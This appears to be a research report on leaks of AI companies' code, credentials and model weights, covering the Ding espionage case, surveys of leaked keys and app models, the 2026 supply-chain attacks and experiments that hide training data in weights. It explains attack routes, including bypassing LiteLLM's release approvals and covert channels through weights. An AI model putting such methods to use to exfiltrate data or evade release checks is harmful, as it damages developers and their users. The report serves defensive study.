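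Automated tests that run a code change before anyone has read it are more vulnerable, so a careful company gives its test machines no access to the model weights and no valuable credentials.

None of these checks limits what an agent can read. Plumb gives the example of GitHub, whose permissions apply to a repository as a whole. An owner can give an agent read-only access or limit it to chosen repositories, but can't use those permissions to hide one folder of a monorepo from someone who may read the rest. An agent that needs a single project's code can therefore read everything in the same repository. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should use separate repositories for code that needs different levels of trust.

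That advice has a drawback, because engineers like monorepos for letting them follow a problem across projects, and coding agents work better in them for the same reason. An agent can also search a million files much faster than a human intruder can, so a hijacked one is close to ideal for an attacker who wants one training method and doesn't know where it is. Avakian tells security teams to start with the credential an agent uses and work out everything that credential lets it read, change or connect to.

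### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, had his own access, whereas Hacktron had to borrow an employee's. According to the US Justice Department's court filings, Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential information about them.

The Justice Department says Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied material from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. A system that monitors the movement of particular files may well miss the same content in a new file.

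The trade secrets in the case concerned the machinery for training and running large models. The Justice Department described them as:

- the design of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and of the systems built around them
- Google's systems based on graphics processors
- the software that lets chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer
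- a custom network card

That list does not include model weights. Much of the material was design documentation, so the case is only partly about stolen source code. A company that had restricted access to its code repository but not to its design documents would have lost much the same information.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese technology company. He later founded his own company in China and acted as its chief executive. The Justice Department says he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

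Google took about 19 months from the first upload to discover the theft. In early December 2023, it noticed a separate, more recent upload and questioned Ding, who said he had wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. According to the indictment, Google found the earlier uploads, which spanned a year, only at the end of that month, after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a company.

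On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, the stolen material ran to more than 2,000 pages. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 6 megabytes of text, so even with diagrams the files were probably too small for an egress limit to stop. Rules about who may change code would not have stopped Ding either, because he didn't need to change any. Tighter limits on who could read the files might have helped, though engineers need to read something about the systems they work on.

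This case is the strongest evidence of the three that someone took confidential material, because jurors heard both sides and had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. But the verdict covers only the theft and the intent behind it. US economic espionage law requires that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but prosecutors do not have to prove that any benefit followed. The conviction therefore doesn't show whether anyone built a better computer with Google's designs.

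### How much weight these accounts can bear

Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from the companies that suffered them. A company has the best records and the most to lose from a bad report, so its statements tend to be accurate and narrow. Anthropic's assurance covered customer data and credentials, and outsiders could test it against the leaked files. OpenAI described "limited reads", which may be true, but it didn't say how many files were read or which ones, and outsiders have no similar way to test its statement.

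Small contradictions between the accounts are a reason for some caution about the details. According to 中新经纬, Discourse said it fixed its flaw on July 25, the day it heard about it. In Hacktron's timeline, Discourse first replied on July 26 and had a fix ready on July 27. Perhaps Discourse protected its own servers on the first day and prepared a fix for other users later. Hacktron isn't a neutral source either, since it sells security services and its post invites readers to get in touch.

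A company's first count can also be unintentionally low. The first indictment of Ding, in March 2024, cited more than 500 files, and a new one eleven months later cited more than 1,000. Google could examine an employee's own account and had the FBI's help. An investigator with only a few days and incomplete logs will probably miss more.

The three cases became public through actions that a competent spy would avoid. Shou posted the Claude Code files on X, Hacktron left its name in a pull request and then wrote about it, and Ding appeared at an investors' event. Someone who quietly read a few hundred lines through an employee's account would not have appeared in these reports, and perhaps not in any log that anyone checked.

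Incidents can also become public late. The OpenAI incident happened in July, and the public learned of it in September. Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI disclosed earlier, previously undisclosed incidents that same week, along with a new disclosure policy. Other known cases, such as the theft of code from the French company Mistral, also involved an attacker's malicious code, which makes it harder to tell what reading the source code alone exposed. These incidents show that code can leak without the weights, but not that this is what usually happens. Nor can anyone use them to estimate how often code leaks or how often a code leak leads to the loss of something else.

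Harm from a leak is even harder to trace. If a thief uses a stolen credential, the login may leave a record that the company can connect to the leak, but using a stolen idea leaves no such record. If a competitor releases an assistant that works in the background like Kairos, its engineers may have read Anthropic's code, read about it in the news, or thought of an obvious idea themselves. Use of a leaked training method is harder to trace than that, because the only sign may be that a rival's next model cost less to train than it otherwise would have, and nobody outside the rival knows what it would have cost.

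## Surveys of credentials and models found in published code

Anthropic said that the leaked Claude Code files contained no credentials. Many other companies have published code that contained credentials, and two security firms have tried to count how often this happens. Academic researchers have taken mobile apps apart to see whether they contained the models. These surveys cover far more cases than the reported incidents, but they measure only what a reader could have taken.

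### Leading AI companies on GitHub

Wiz's *Exposure Report* covers Forbes magazine's AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that includes Anthropic but not publicly traded companies such as Google and Microsoft. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) names the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy. They excluded the few companies with no presence on GitHub. Of the rest, 65 percent, or roughly 30 companies, had leaked at least one verified credential.

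A basic scan reads the files in a company's own public repositories. Wiz also searched old versions of the code, logs from automated workflows, gists (short snippets posted on GitHub) and forks (copies of a repository made to work on separately), including deleted forks. It then searched the personal public repositories of employees and contributors, whom it found through their account names, code contributions and matching accounts on other sites.

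Wiz's wider search found a leaked credential from a company that had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. It found no leaks from another company, which had 60 public repositories and 28 members. A company can therefore keep all its own code private and still leak a key through an employee's side project.

The most serious case involved a company that did not allow Wiz to name it. A deleted fork held a token for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models, that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees of the same company had also leaked keys for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, which exposed the training data for many private models. In both leaks, the public code contained credentials for the confidential assets rather than the assets themselves.

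Wiz's other named examples were less dramatic. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, had leaked keys that would let someone manage the company's account on its own monitoring service and list the account's members. The voice company ElevenLabs had left a key for its own service in a settings file. Wiz doesn't say how many of the leaks could have exposed models or training data, so the 65 percent figure can't be read as the share of companies whose models were at risk.

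Wiz calls the credentials verified but doesn't describe its test. The usual test is to send a key to its service and see whether the service accepts it. Wiz probably did something similar with the Hugging Face token, since it could count the models the token gave access to.

Wiz sells security products, and its first recommendation is that companies scan their public code for credentials, so it has a reason to look hard for leaks and publicise them. However, it also reported a result that went against its own hypothesis that every AI company with a large enough presence on GitHub would have exposed something.

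### Counting leaks across GitHub

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers all of public GitHub. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, detected 28.65 million new ones in public commits during 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. That is about 15 per 1,000 commits. RAND's 2024 threat model cited a rate of 5.5 per 1,000, though the two figures may use different counting methods.

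Credentials for AI services made up 1,275,105 of the total, up 81 percent from the year before. Some of that increase may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services.

Counts of leaked credentials depend heavily on how false alarms are filtered out. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle keys, cites GitGuardian's earlier count of 23,770,171 for 2024. GitGuardian's current chart shows about 21 million for the same year, because the company has since improved its screening and rescanned the old data. The paper calls the count a vendor's measurement and "not a census", and warns that detecting a credential doesn't show that it worked or that anyone exploited it.

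GitGuardian doesn't test every credential in its main count. If a type of key has a distinctive format, the company counts every match. For types that produce many false alarms, it counts a match only after judging the first occurrence valid. Two smaller samples give a better idea of how many credentials work:

- In configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked, or 8.8 percent.
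- On company servers that anyone could reach by mistake, it found 80,000 credentials, of which about 10,000 worked.

These shares are minimums because GitGuardian cannot test many kinds of credential. The company also estimates that about a tenth of valid credentials open only unimportant things, such as test accounts.

Across 2025, commits that developers wrote with Claude Code leaked credentials at about twice the average rate. The rate peaked in August at 31 per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, roughly the same as for developers working without AI. GitGuardian thinks the fall is due to better models or better habits among their users. It also found that popular setup guides told people to put keys directly into configuration files, so some of the people who leaked keys had followed those instructions.

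#### Private repositories

GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2 percent of internal repositories, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. The internal figure is the most relevant to someone who has broken into a company. GitGuardian attributes the difference to developers taking less care when they expect no outsider to read their code. The internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may have bought the product because they already had a problem, so the average across all companies could be lower.

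An intruder who can read private code probably has a fair chance of finding a key to another system. The intruder may also find keys outside the code, because 28 percent of the internal incidents GitGuardian recorded came only from tools such as Slack, where people paste passwords during urgent fixes.

GitGuardian's figures don't show how often such a key gives access to model weights, because the firm sorts credentials by service and estimated risk. A key for cloud storage might give access to a model or only to unrelated files. Neither firm measured how many of the keys thieves had used. Normally, only the service that accepts a key would have the login records to show that.

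### Why deleting a credential is not enough

Deleting a key from the code creates a new commit but leaves the key in the earlier ones. Anyone who downloads the full repository can search its history as easily as the current files.

*Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reports that a credential scanner found leaks in 682 open-source Android projects, or 19.2 percent of those scanned. The scanner counted 829,580 leaks, an average of more than 1,200 per affected project. Many of these are probably repeats or false alarms, so the share of projects is more informative than the total. Credentials for cloud services appeared unusually often in files that build tools had generated, which developers rarely read.

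The owner of a repository can rewrite its history to remove the key, but this doesn't change copies on other people's computers, and forks may keep the old commits. Wiz found the token for the 1,000 private models in a deleted fork.

Revoking a credential works because the service then rejects every copy, including copies the owner doesn't know about. When companies took exposed servers offline, outsiders could no longer reach the files, but GitGuardian found that some of the credentials exposed in those files still worked.

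Many owners never cancel a leaked key. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. This is probably because cancelling a key breaks every program that uses it, and a company may have copied the key into build systems, settings files and suppliers' tools without keeping a list. Owners also have to learn of a leak before they can act on it, and almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies reached no one or got no reply.

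### Models inside mobile apps

A leaked key gives access to an asset stored elsewhere, but many mobile apps run a model on the phone and include its weights in the download, so no key is needed. Running the model there keeps the user's photos or speech off the developer's servers and lets the app work offline. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of on-device AI, that it also moves the model outside the boundary the developer controls. The phone's owner can read the app's files, run the app and inspect its memory.

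Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, carried out the first large study of how developers protect the models in their apps. They downloaded 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores, unpacked them automatically and searched for model files. Encrypted files look like random data, so they measured how random each file was to judge whether it was encrypted. They found no encryption in 41 percent of the apps with models. Anyone could get those models by downloading and unpacking the apps.

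Encryption can't fully protect a model, because the app has to decrypt it before using it. Sun and colleagues ran some of the protected apps on their own phones and searched memory for the decrypted copy. This worked even for an app that encrypted its models twice. They call the method unsophisticated and report that they could still extract models from 66 percent of the protected apps.

That percentage comes from a small sample. The team tried 82 apps but could get only 29 to run their models, partly because banking and loan apps required a local bank account or phone number. It recovered models from 18 of the 29, which is 62 percent, not 66. However, app makers often buy the same model from the same supplier, and 347 apps in the collection used the recovered models.

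#### Later studies

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran the earlier study's tools on a larger, newer collection of Android apps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, examined apps from Google Play that use TensorFlow Lite, a common format for models on phones. They wanted to add hidden ownership marks to the models, which required extracting them first. They did both for 327 of 403 apps (81 percent). The table compares Nayan and colleagues' results with those of the earlier study.

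| Study | Collection | Models without encryption | Encrypted models recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 apps, 1,468 with models | In 41% of apps with models | From 18 of 29 apps |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 apps, 16,500 models | 49% of models | 0 of 10 models |

The table doesn't show a trend, because one study counted apps and the other counted models. Protection also varied by store in the first study, where 26 percent of Google Play apps with models used encryption, compared with 66 percent in one of the Chinese stores. But both studies found that many developers had not protected their models at all.

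Nayan and colleagues failed to recover any encrypted models, mostly because some apps resisted the tools and others required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts. In a pilot test, Huang and colleagues found that the older method missed nearly half of the encrypted models, so they filled in missing details by also tracking how each app handled its model while running. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes DeMistify, an automated tool that could reuse the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

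Some developers try to hide the model by compiling it into the program, leaving no separate model file to copy. The same review describes a system that turned such programs back into ordinary models and recovered 18 common ones with 99 percent accuracy. A stronger defence is to run the model in a part of the phone's processor that other software can't inspect. But Sun and colleagues noted that more than half of the apps with models used the graphics chip for speed, and the protected area can't easily use that chip.

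Not all of these models were secret. Developers can put a free public model in an app unchanged, and encrypting it would achieve little. When Nayan and colleagues removed duplicates, the share of unencrypted models fell from 49 to 34 percent, so models shared by many apps were less likely to be encrypted. Free models may partly explain this. Other models were clearly commercial products. Sun and colleagues cite a price of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence for one supplier's face-recognition software.

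The models were also far smaller than those behind chatbots. The ones whose sizes Sun and colleagues list were no larger than 20 megabytes, and a model with a trillion two-byte weights would be 100,000 times as large. A company that runs its largest models only on its own servers doesn't expose them in this way when people install its app.

#### Apple's built-in models

Apple puts models into its operating systems to filter text messages, recognise gestures and predict when a battery will finish charging. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles, mostly from system software that anyone can download. They found readable weights in 368 of them. Apple had compiled many of the models into an undocumented format, but the researchers wrote tools that converted 155 of these into a form ordinary software could load.

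Some of the 368 are duplicates, since Apple often ships identical files on several devices. The count also depends on a fairly loose test. In 43 of the 281 weight files that passed it, every number in the sample was the same, which is weak evidence of a real model. Without those files, the readable data falls from 370 to 177 megabytes. The researchers still regard 368 as a minimum, because their scan could have missed weights in compressed files.

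Even with the weights, the researchers did not always have a complete system. For the American English message filter, they could not find the component that turns text into the numbers the model takes as input, so they built a substitute and warned that their results might not match the real filter's behaviour. A thief who gets the weights but not the surrounding code could face the same problem, though the app or operating system usually contains both.

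One model's description also included the address of an internal Apple storage folder. The researchers tried the address from outside and got only "not found" errors, so knowing it did not give them access. They reported the address to Apple, along with some internal build codes and a crash, and Apple replied that none of the three crossed a security boundary. They did not report the readable weights, so it isn't clear whether Apple considers them confidential.

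## Incidents in which malicious code ran on developers' systems

The surveys measured what a reader could have taken from published code. In 2026 several attackers went beyond reading code and ran their own programs on computers belonging to AI developers and their suppliers. Often the victims downloaded the attackers' code themselves, inside software they already used and trusted.

### From an altered package to a stolen key

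Many programs depend on dozens or hundreds of packages, which developers download from public registries such as npm and its Python equivalent, PyPI. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package can add a few lines of malicious code to it. Any program set up to fetch the latest version will get that code with its next update, without anyone deciding to install it.

On a laptop, the malicious code runs with the permissions of the logged-in user. It may be able to do more on a build server, which tests and publishes a company's software, because such servers often store the credentials for releasing new versions. The code can be hard to spot because ordinary build tools also routinely read settings files and contact the internet.

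The code then searches for credentials, which developers keep in fairly predictable places, including settings files and environment variables (values a program receives when it starts). A key is a few kilobytes at most, so an egress limit would hardly slow the code down as it sends hundreds of keys to the attacker.

The consequences of stolen credentials depend on what they open. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security company Socket told victims of one attack to replace their npm publishing tokens first, then their credentials for GitHub, Amazon's cloud service, vaults (services that store other secrets) and Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. The order makes sense because a publishing token lets the attack spread to new victims, a GitHub token opens private code, and a cloud credential may open the storage where a company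 keeps its data or models.

An attacker who infects one machine therefore usually needs several more steps to reach a developer's model weights. Source code is easier to reach, because a programmer's laptop normally has copies of some repositories and permission to fetch more.

RAND's experts had thought that amateurs could manage a supply-chain attack, but the groups behind the 2026 attacks were more experienced than that.

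### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a collection of free software for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that on May 11, 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in TanStack's publishing process and released 84 malicious files across 42 packages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, the group's code took over the machine that builds TanStack's packages during a build. TanStack's own release system, not someone with a stolen npm password, then published the malicious versions, so a user who checked their origin would have correctly seen TanStack as the source.

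The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which Socket says began on April 29. The campaign used a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. On May 11 alone, it contaminated more than 170 packages. Most were unrelated to AI, but the worm also reached two companies that train large models.

#### Mistral

The worm also reached the French AI company Mistral, whose security advisory traces the incident to a developer's device (Mistral, 2026). It then published contaminated versions of the packages that Mistral's customers use to call its models from their own programs, exposing those customers to the same risk Mistral had faced from TanStack.

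The worm put nine malicious versions on npm and one on PyPI, and each set stayed up for roughly three hours. The malicious code in the npm versions did nothing because it depended on a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version worked on Linux computers, where it started a background process that collected credentials when a program loaded it. Most servers run Linux, so this restriction probably didn't limit the attackers much.

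Some companies that use Mistral's models were safe because of how they had written their software. LiteLLM, which makes a tool for connecting programs to AI services, said it had never installed the Mistral package because it sends requests to Mistral directly.

After the attack, a seller offered about 450 repositories, supposedly Mistral's, for $25,000, or about $56 each, which seems low for a leading AI company's private code. The price is weak evidence that the code was fake or worthless, because few people have the computing power to use stolen training methods, and few of those would want to deal with a criminal. It is also hard to judge the contents from the number of repositories, which could hold anything from training code to old documentation.

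Mistral's advisory doesn't mention the repositories or the offer. It says the investigation found "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure", but doesn't define that phrase or separately mention weights, training data or users' messages. Most readers would assume the phrase covers the servers where Mistral keeps these. It may not cover code on a developer's laptop or an outside hosting service, so the statement could be true even if the seller had Mistral's code.

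Whether Mistral's code was sold in September is disputed. Mistral's advisory can't settle this, because the company closed its investigation on May 14, two days after first publishing the advisory. Even if the sale took place, it wouldn't prove a second theft, because the same files can be sold more than once.

#### OpenAI

The worm also got onto two employees' devices at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the worm gained access to some of the internal repositories those employees could open and took "only limited credential material" from them, but no other information or code.

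This is plausible, because the worm was built to look for credentials. A program that can search a repository for keys can normally copy the rest of it too, so OpenAI's code seems to have stayed private mainly because the worm wasn't designed to copy it. Counting the Hacktron case in July, outsiders gained access to OpenAI's private code twice in less than three months.

The repositories contained the certificates OpenAI used to sign its apps so that phones and computers could recognise them as genuine. A criminal with these certificates could try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as the real one. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so, but it replaced the certificates as a precaution and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12.

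The certificates protect the integrity of OpenAI's apps, so the danger was to people who install those apps. They would not have helped anyone get access to a model. But their presence in the repositories shows that a large AI company had stored valuable keys with its code, where an attacker could reach them by compromising the laptop of an employee with access.

OpenAI immediately replaced the credentials in the affected repositories. It left the old Mac certificate valid for another month because revoking it could have stopped people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, it arranged for Apple's systems to refuse approval to any new software signed with that certificate.

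OpenAI was already introducing a defence that would have worked. After an earlier attack on a different package, it began setting its computers to reject newly released packages, since others often discover a malicious version within hours. The two infected devices had not yet received the new settings.

OpenAI says it found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or compromised its production systems or intellectual property, which would normally include weights and training methods. It hired an outside forensics firm to help, which makes the statement somewhat more credible, although outsiders can't check the records behind it. OpenAI also reported no misuse of the stolen credentials, but it published that only two days after the attack, when the attackers might not have tried them yet.

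### LiteLLM in March

TeamPCP had previously attacked LiteLLM, an open-source library used by AI companies that gives programs a single way to call models from many providers. A computer that runs LiteLLM is likely to hold keys for several AI services, which makes it a good place to look for credentials. The library has more than 97 million downloads a month, according to CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*.

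The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's build system used to scan software for known flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says the attack began on March 19, when the attackers changed the version labels that other projects use to download Trivy so that the labels pointed to a malicious release. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the probable source of the compromise and says the attackers seem to have uploaded two bad versions of LiteLLM to PyPI on March 24, bypassing the project's normal release process.

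LiteLLM's package on PyPI contained malicious code that was not in its public source code on GitHub, so even a careful reading of all the source would not have revealed it. Publishing code lets outsiders check it, but they also need a way to confirm that their computers are running the same code.

The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys programmers use to log in to servers. They sent what they found to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM told anyone who had installed its package in the about five hours after the first upload to check their systems.

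The malicious versions of LiteLLM might have lasted much longer if the attackers had not made a mistake. One version started whenever the computer ran any Python program, and it ran a Python program itself, so it kept launching more copies of itself. According to Snyk, a programmer named McMahon noticed that his computer had run out of memory, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published what he had found.

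LiteLLM's official ready-made package for servers locks each dependency to a fixed version, so its users were safe, but many others were not. Infostealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* describes a collection of 433,909 stolen files and links 118,829 of them, all copied from build machines, to 2,488 company web domains. CPO Magazine reports more than 434,000 affected build pipelines, but this is almost certainly the number of files, rounded up and mislabelled, since one pipeline can produce many files. Both accounts give a similar number of companies.

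CPO Magazine reports that the stolen credentials totaled 153 gigabytes. If that is right, everything the attackers collected from some 2,500 companies would be less than a tenth the size of one model with a trillion two-byte weights. The software collected text, and someone would have had to use the credentials to get anything larger.

#### Training data at Mercor

This seems to have happened at Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Such a supplier may hold some of the data a developer wants to keep secret, along with instructions to the experts that reveal what the developer is trying to teach its models.

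Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then said it had Mercor's data. It isn't clear how the gang got the data, though security researchers at Wiz thought TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and other groups.

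According to Nolan, Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. There were also reports, which Nolan described as unconfirmed, that the thieves had taken customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

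The larger figure, four terabytes, is possible. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, says that the intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and March 30 and downloaded data from them. At 100 megabits per second, copying four terabytes would take less than four days. But Mercor interviews people by video, and Nolan notes that a terabyte holds about 1,000 hours of video. The four terabytes could therefore be mostly recordings, with very little that an AI developer would consider a trade secret.

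Six days would also have been long enough to copy a model with a trillion two-byte weights more than three times. But Mercor's account doesn't suggest that the intruder found any weights there, and a supplier of training data would have little reason to keep a customer's model.

In April, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. It said the attack had exposed training methods that "may be" among the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The investigations show that the companies were worried about what the thieves might have taken, but they don't confirm that any training methods were stolen.

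On June 25, Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation, conducted with help from Google's security company Mandiant and others. The company confirmed that the attack had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It called the effect on customer information "very limited", explaining that many customers work on their own platforms rather than Mercor's. It found no effect on employee data.

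This neither confirms nor rules out the loss of training data, because "very limited" is more than nothing and "many" customers is not all of them. Even a few pages of instructions for experts, a tiny share of Mercor's files, could reveal something important about a customer's next model. Mercor says it gave each customer the findings that concerned it, so the developers may know much more than the public.

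Some smaller points in Mercor's public statements are also open to doubt. It told the experts that LiteLLM was a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy, not LiteLLM. It also wrote that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in recent months, but Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had stopped using Mercor after a security review. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab. The confirmed loss is personal data and some customer information, and the theft of developers' training datasets is still an unconfirmed claim.

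### LiteLLM in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after the March attack, adding isolated environments and stronger checks. In October, another attacker used the rebuilt system to publish malware. That attack began with a key in a public repository, so it also shows how someone who can read a project's code can become able to run malicious code.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports, based on LiteLLM's own investigation, that on May 27 someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to a system that runs its AI agents. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and put the exposed keys on a list to cancel, but never cancelled the master key. Like most of the old credentials that GitGuardian retested, the key still worked on October 10, more than four months after the leak.

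On that day the attacker used it to enter the agent system and took a GitHub token. The agents needed the token to propose code changes, but LiteLLM hadn't restricted it to that purpose. The token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub account, so it gave the attacker full control over every repository.

The attacker then added code to temporary copies of two internal repositories. No colleague had to approve the change before GitHub automatically ran the code, which sent out the access tokens of two engineers. This took about a minute. The attacker deleted the records of both runs a few minutes later.

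Eleven days after that, the attacker switched off the rules protecting the main code and pointed the release system at a repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. Normally a release also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But that week the company had relaxed the rule so that it could release updates more often, and any two engineers could now approve one. The system couldn't check whether two different people were using the accounts, so the attacker, who had tokens for two engineers, was able to request the release with one and approve it with the other.

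LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October. The signature was genuine, but it proved only that LiteLLM's system had made the package, and the attacker controlled that system by then. In March, the attackers had bypassed the pipeline, so a missing signature might have revealed the attack.

A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack 26 minutes after the package appeared on PyPI, and PyPI blocked the package after about an hour and three quarters. The package stole credentials and installed tools for running further code on the victim's computer. LiteLLM has investigated and explained how the malicious release reached PyPI, but much less is public about what the malware took from those who installed it. LiteLLM said that customers on its private enterprise release had not received the malicious package.

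The company later began giving customers its most serious security fixes privately before publishing them, because an attacker with AI agents can study a public fix and quickly work out how to exploit computers that don't have it yet. LiteLLM is still open source and eventually publishes every fix, but for a short time before that it relies on attackers not having read the code.

### A data-processing machine at Hugging Face

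In July, an attacker broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face by running code on a machine that processes datasets from outside the company, rather than through a trusted package. Many AI companies run such machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how far the code could reach.

The intruder started on a machine that only converted datasets, then gained control of the underlying computer, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and clusters (groups of machines that work together), and got into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company confirmed that the intruder had accessed several credentials and "a limited set of internal datasets", but did not describe what the datasets contained. The intruder could get this far because the machine running the data-processing code provided a route to other systems, even if the code itself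 held no secrets.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. These findings don't show whether the private models that customers store on the site stayed confidential. On July 16 the company was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data.

### What the attackers took

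There is no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights in any of these cases. The attackers and sellers didn't mention such weights in their reported claims either, though they had an incentive to exaggerate.

That is only limited reassurance. Of the victims, only OpenAI and Mistral are known for developing their own large models, and Mistral has published the weights of many of its models. Both companies described what was safe in broad terms and did not specifically mention weights. The malware in the TanStack and LiteLLM attacks targeted credentials, so these incidents provide little evidence about whether an attacker looking for weights could have reached them.

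| Incident (2026) | Access gained | Assets confirmed lost | Assets only claimed lost | Assets reported safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Ability to publish packages on PyPI | Credentials of users, including Mercor | Credentials from about 2,500 companies, by outside counts | LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, unaltered |
| Mercor, March | Some internal systems for about six days | Personal data of some experts; some customer information | Up to 4 terabytes, including source code; customers' training data and methods | Employee data |
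| Mistral, May | A developer's device; ability to publish customer packages | No confidential model assets | About 450 repositories | "Global infrastructure" |
| OpenAI, May | Two employees' devices; some internal repositories | A limited number of credentials | None | User data, production systems, intellectual property |
| Hugging Face, July | A data-processing machine, then several internal clusters | Several credentials; the intruder also accessed some internal datasets | None | Public models, public datasets and published software, unaltered |
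| LiteLLM, October | All of the company's repositories; its release system | The master key's secrecy; GitHub tokens of an owner and two engineers | None | Earlier versions; the private enterprise release |

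## Experiments with altered training code

The malware in the TanStack and LiteLLM attacks needed an internet connection to send stolen credentials to the attackers. A developer with especially sensitive data could prevent this by training on machines with no connection. But the developer will eventually move the finished weights off those machines to publish or use the model. Since 2017, researchers have shown in laboratory experiments that altered training code can hide private information in the weights it produces. The weights then serve as a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. An attacker who later downloads the model, or in some cases only asks it questions, can recover the information.

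The attacker doesn't have to break into the developer's network, but must get altered code into the training software, for example through a dependency. Someone who can only read the training code can't use this method.

### Two ways to get data out of a sealed machine

The idea goes back to *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017). Song and colleagues considered organisations that have private data but little expertise, and that train models with someone else's code. Online marketplaces already sold such code, and some could cut a program off from the internet while it ran on a customer's data. Song and colleagues assumed that this isolation worked perfectly, so the seller of the code couldn't see the data, watch the training or receive any signal from the program. In their scenario, the customer tested the finished model's accuracy and released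 the model if the results were good.

The first method writes data into the weights. Computers usually store a weight with more digits than the model needs, so altered code can replace the last few binary digits with pieces of the training data and hardly change the model's answers. Other versions adjust the weights during training so that their values, or only their plus and minus signs, encode the private data. The attacker needs a copy of the weights to read the data back. With this method, Song and colleagues made a text classifier that leaked 70 percent of its 10,000 training documents without losing accuracy.

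The second method works even if the attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. The altered code adds made-up examples to the training data and chooses their labels so that, read in order, they encode private data. The model memorises these labels while it learns its real task. Later the attacker recreates the made-up inputs, submits them and reads the private data from the answers. A model with two possible answers reveals only one bit (a 0 or a 1) per input. Even so, the researchers reconstructed 17 complete photographs of faces from a model that classified faces as male or female.

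Princeton CITP's *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, a plain-language account of this work, points out that the second method needs only a simple change to the data-preparation code. A reviewer who checked only the training procedure would have found nothing wrong.

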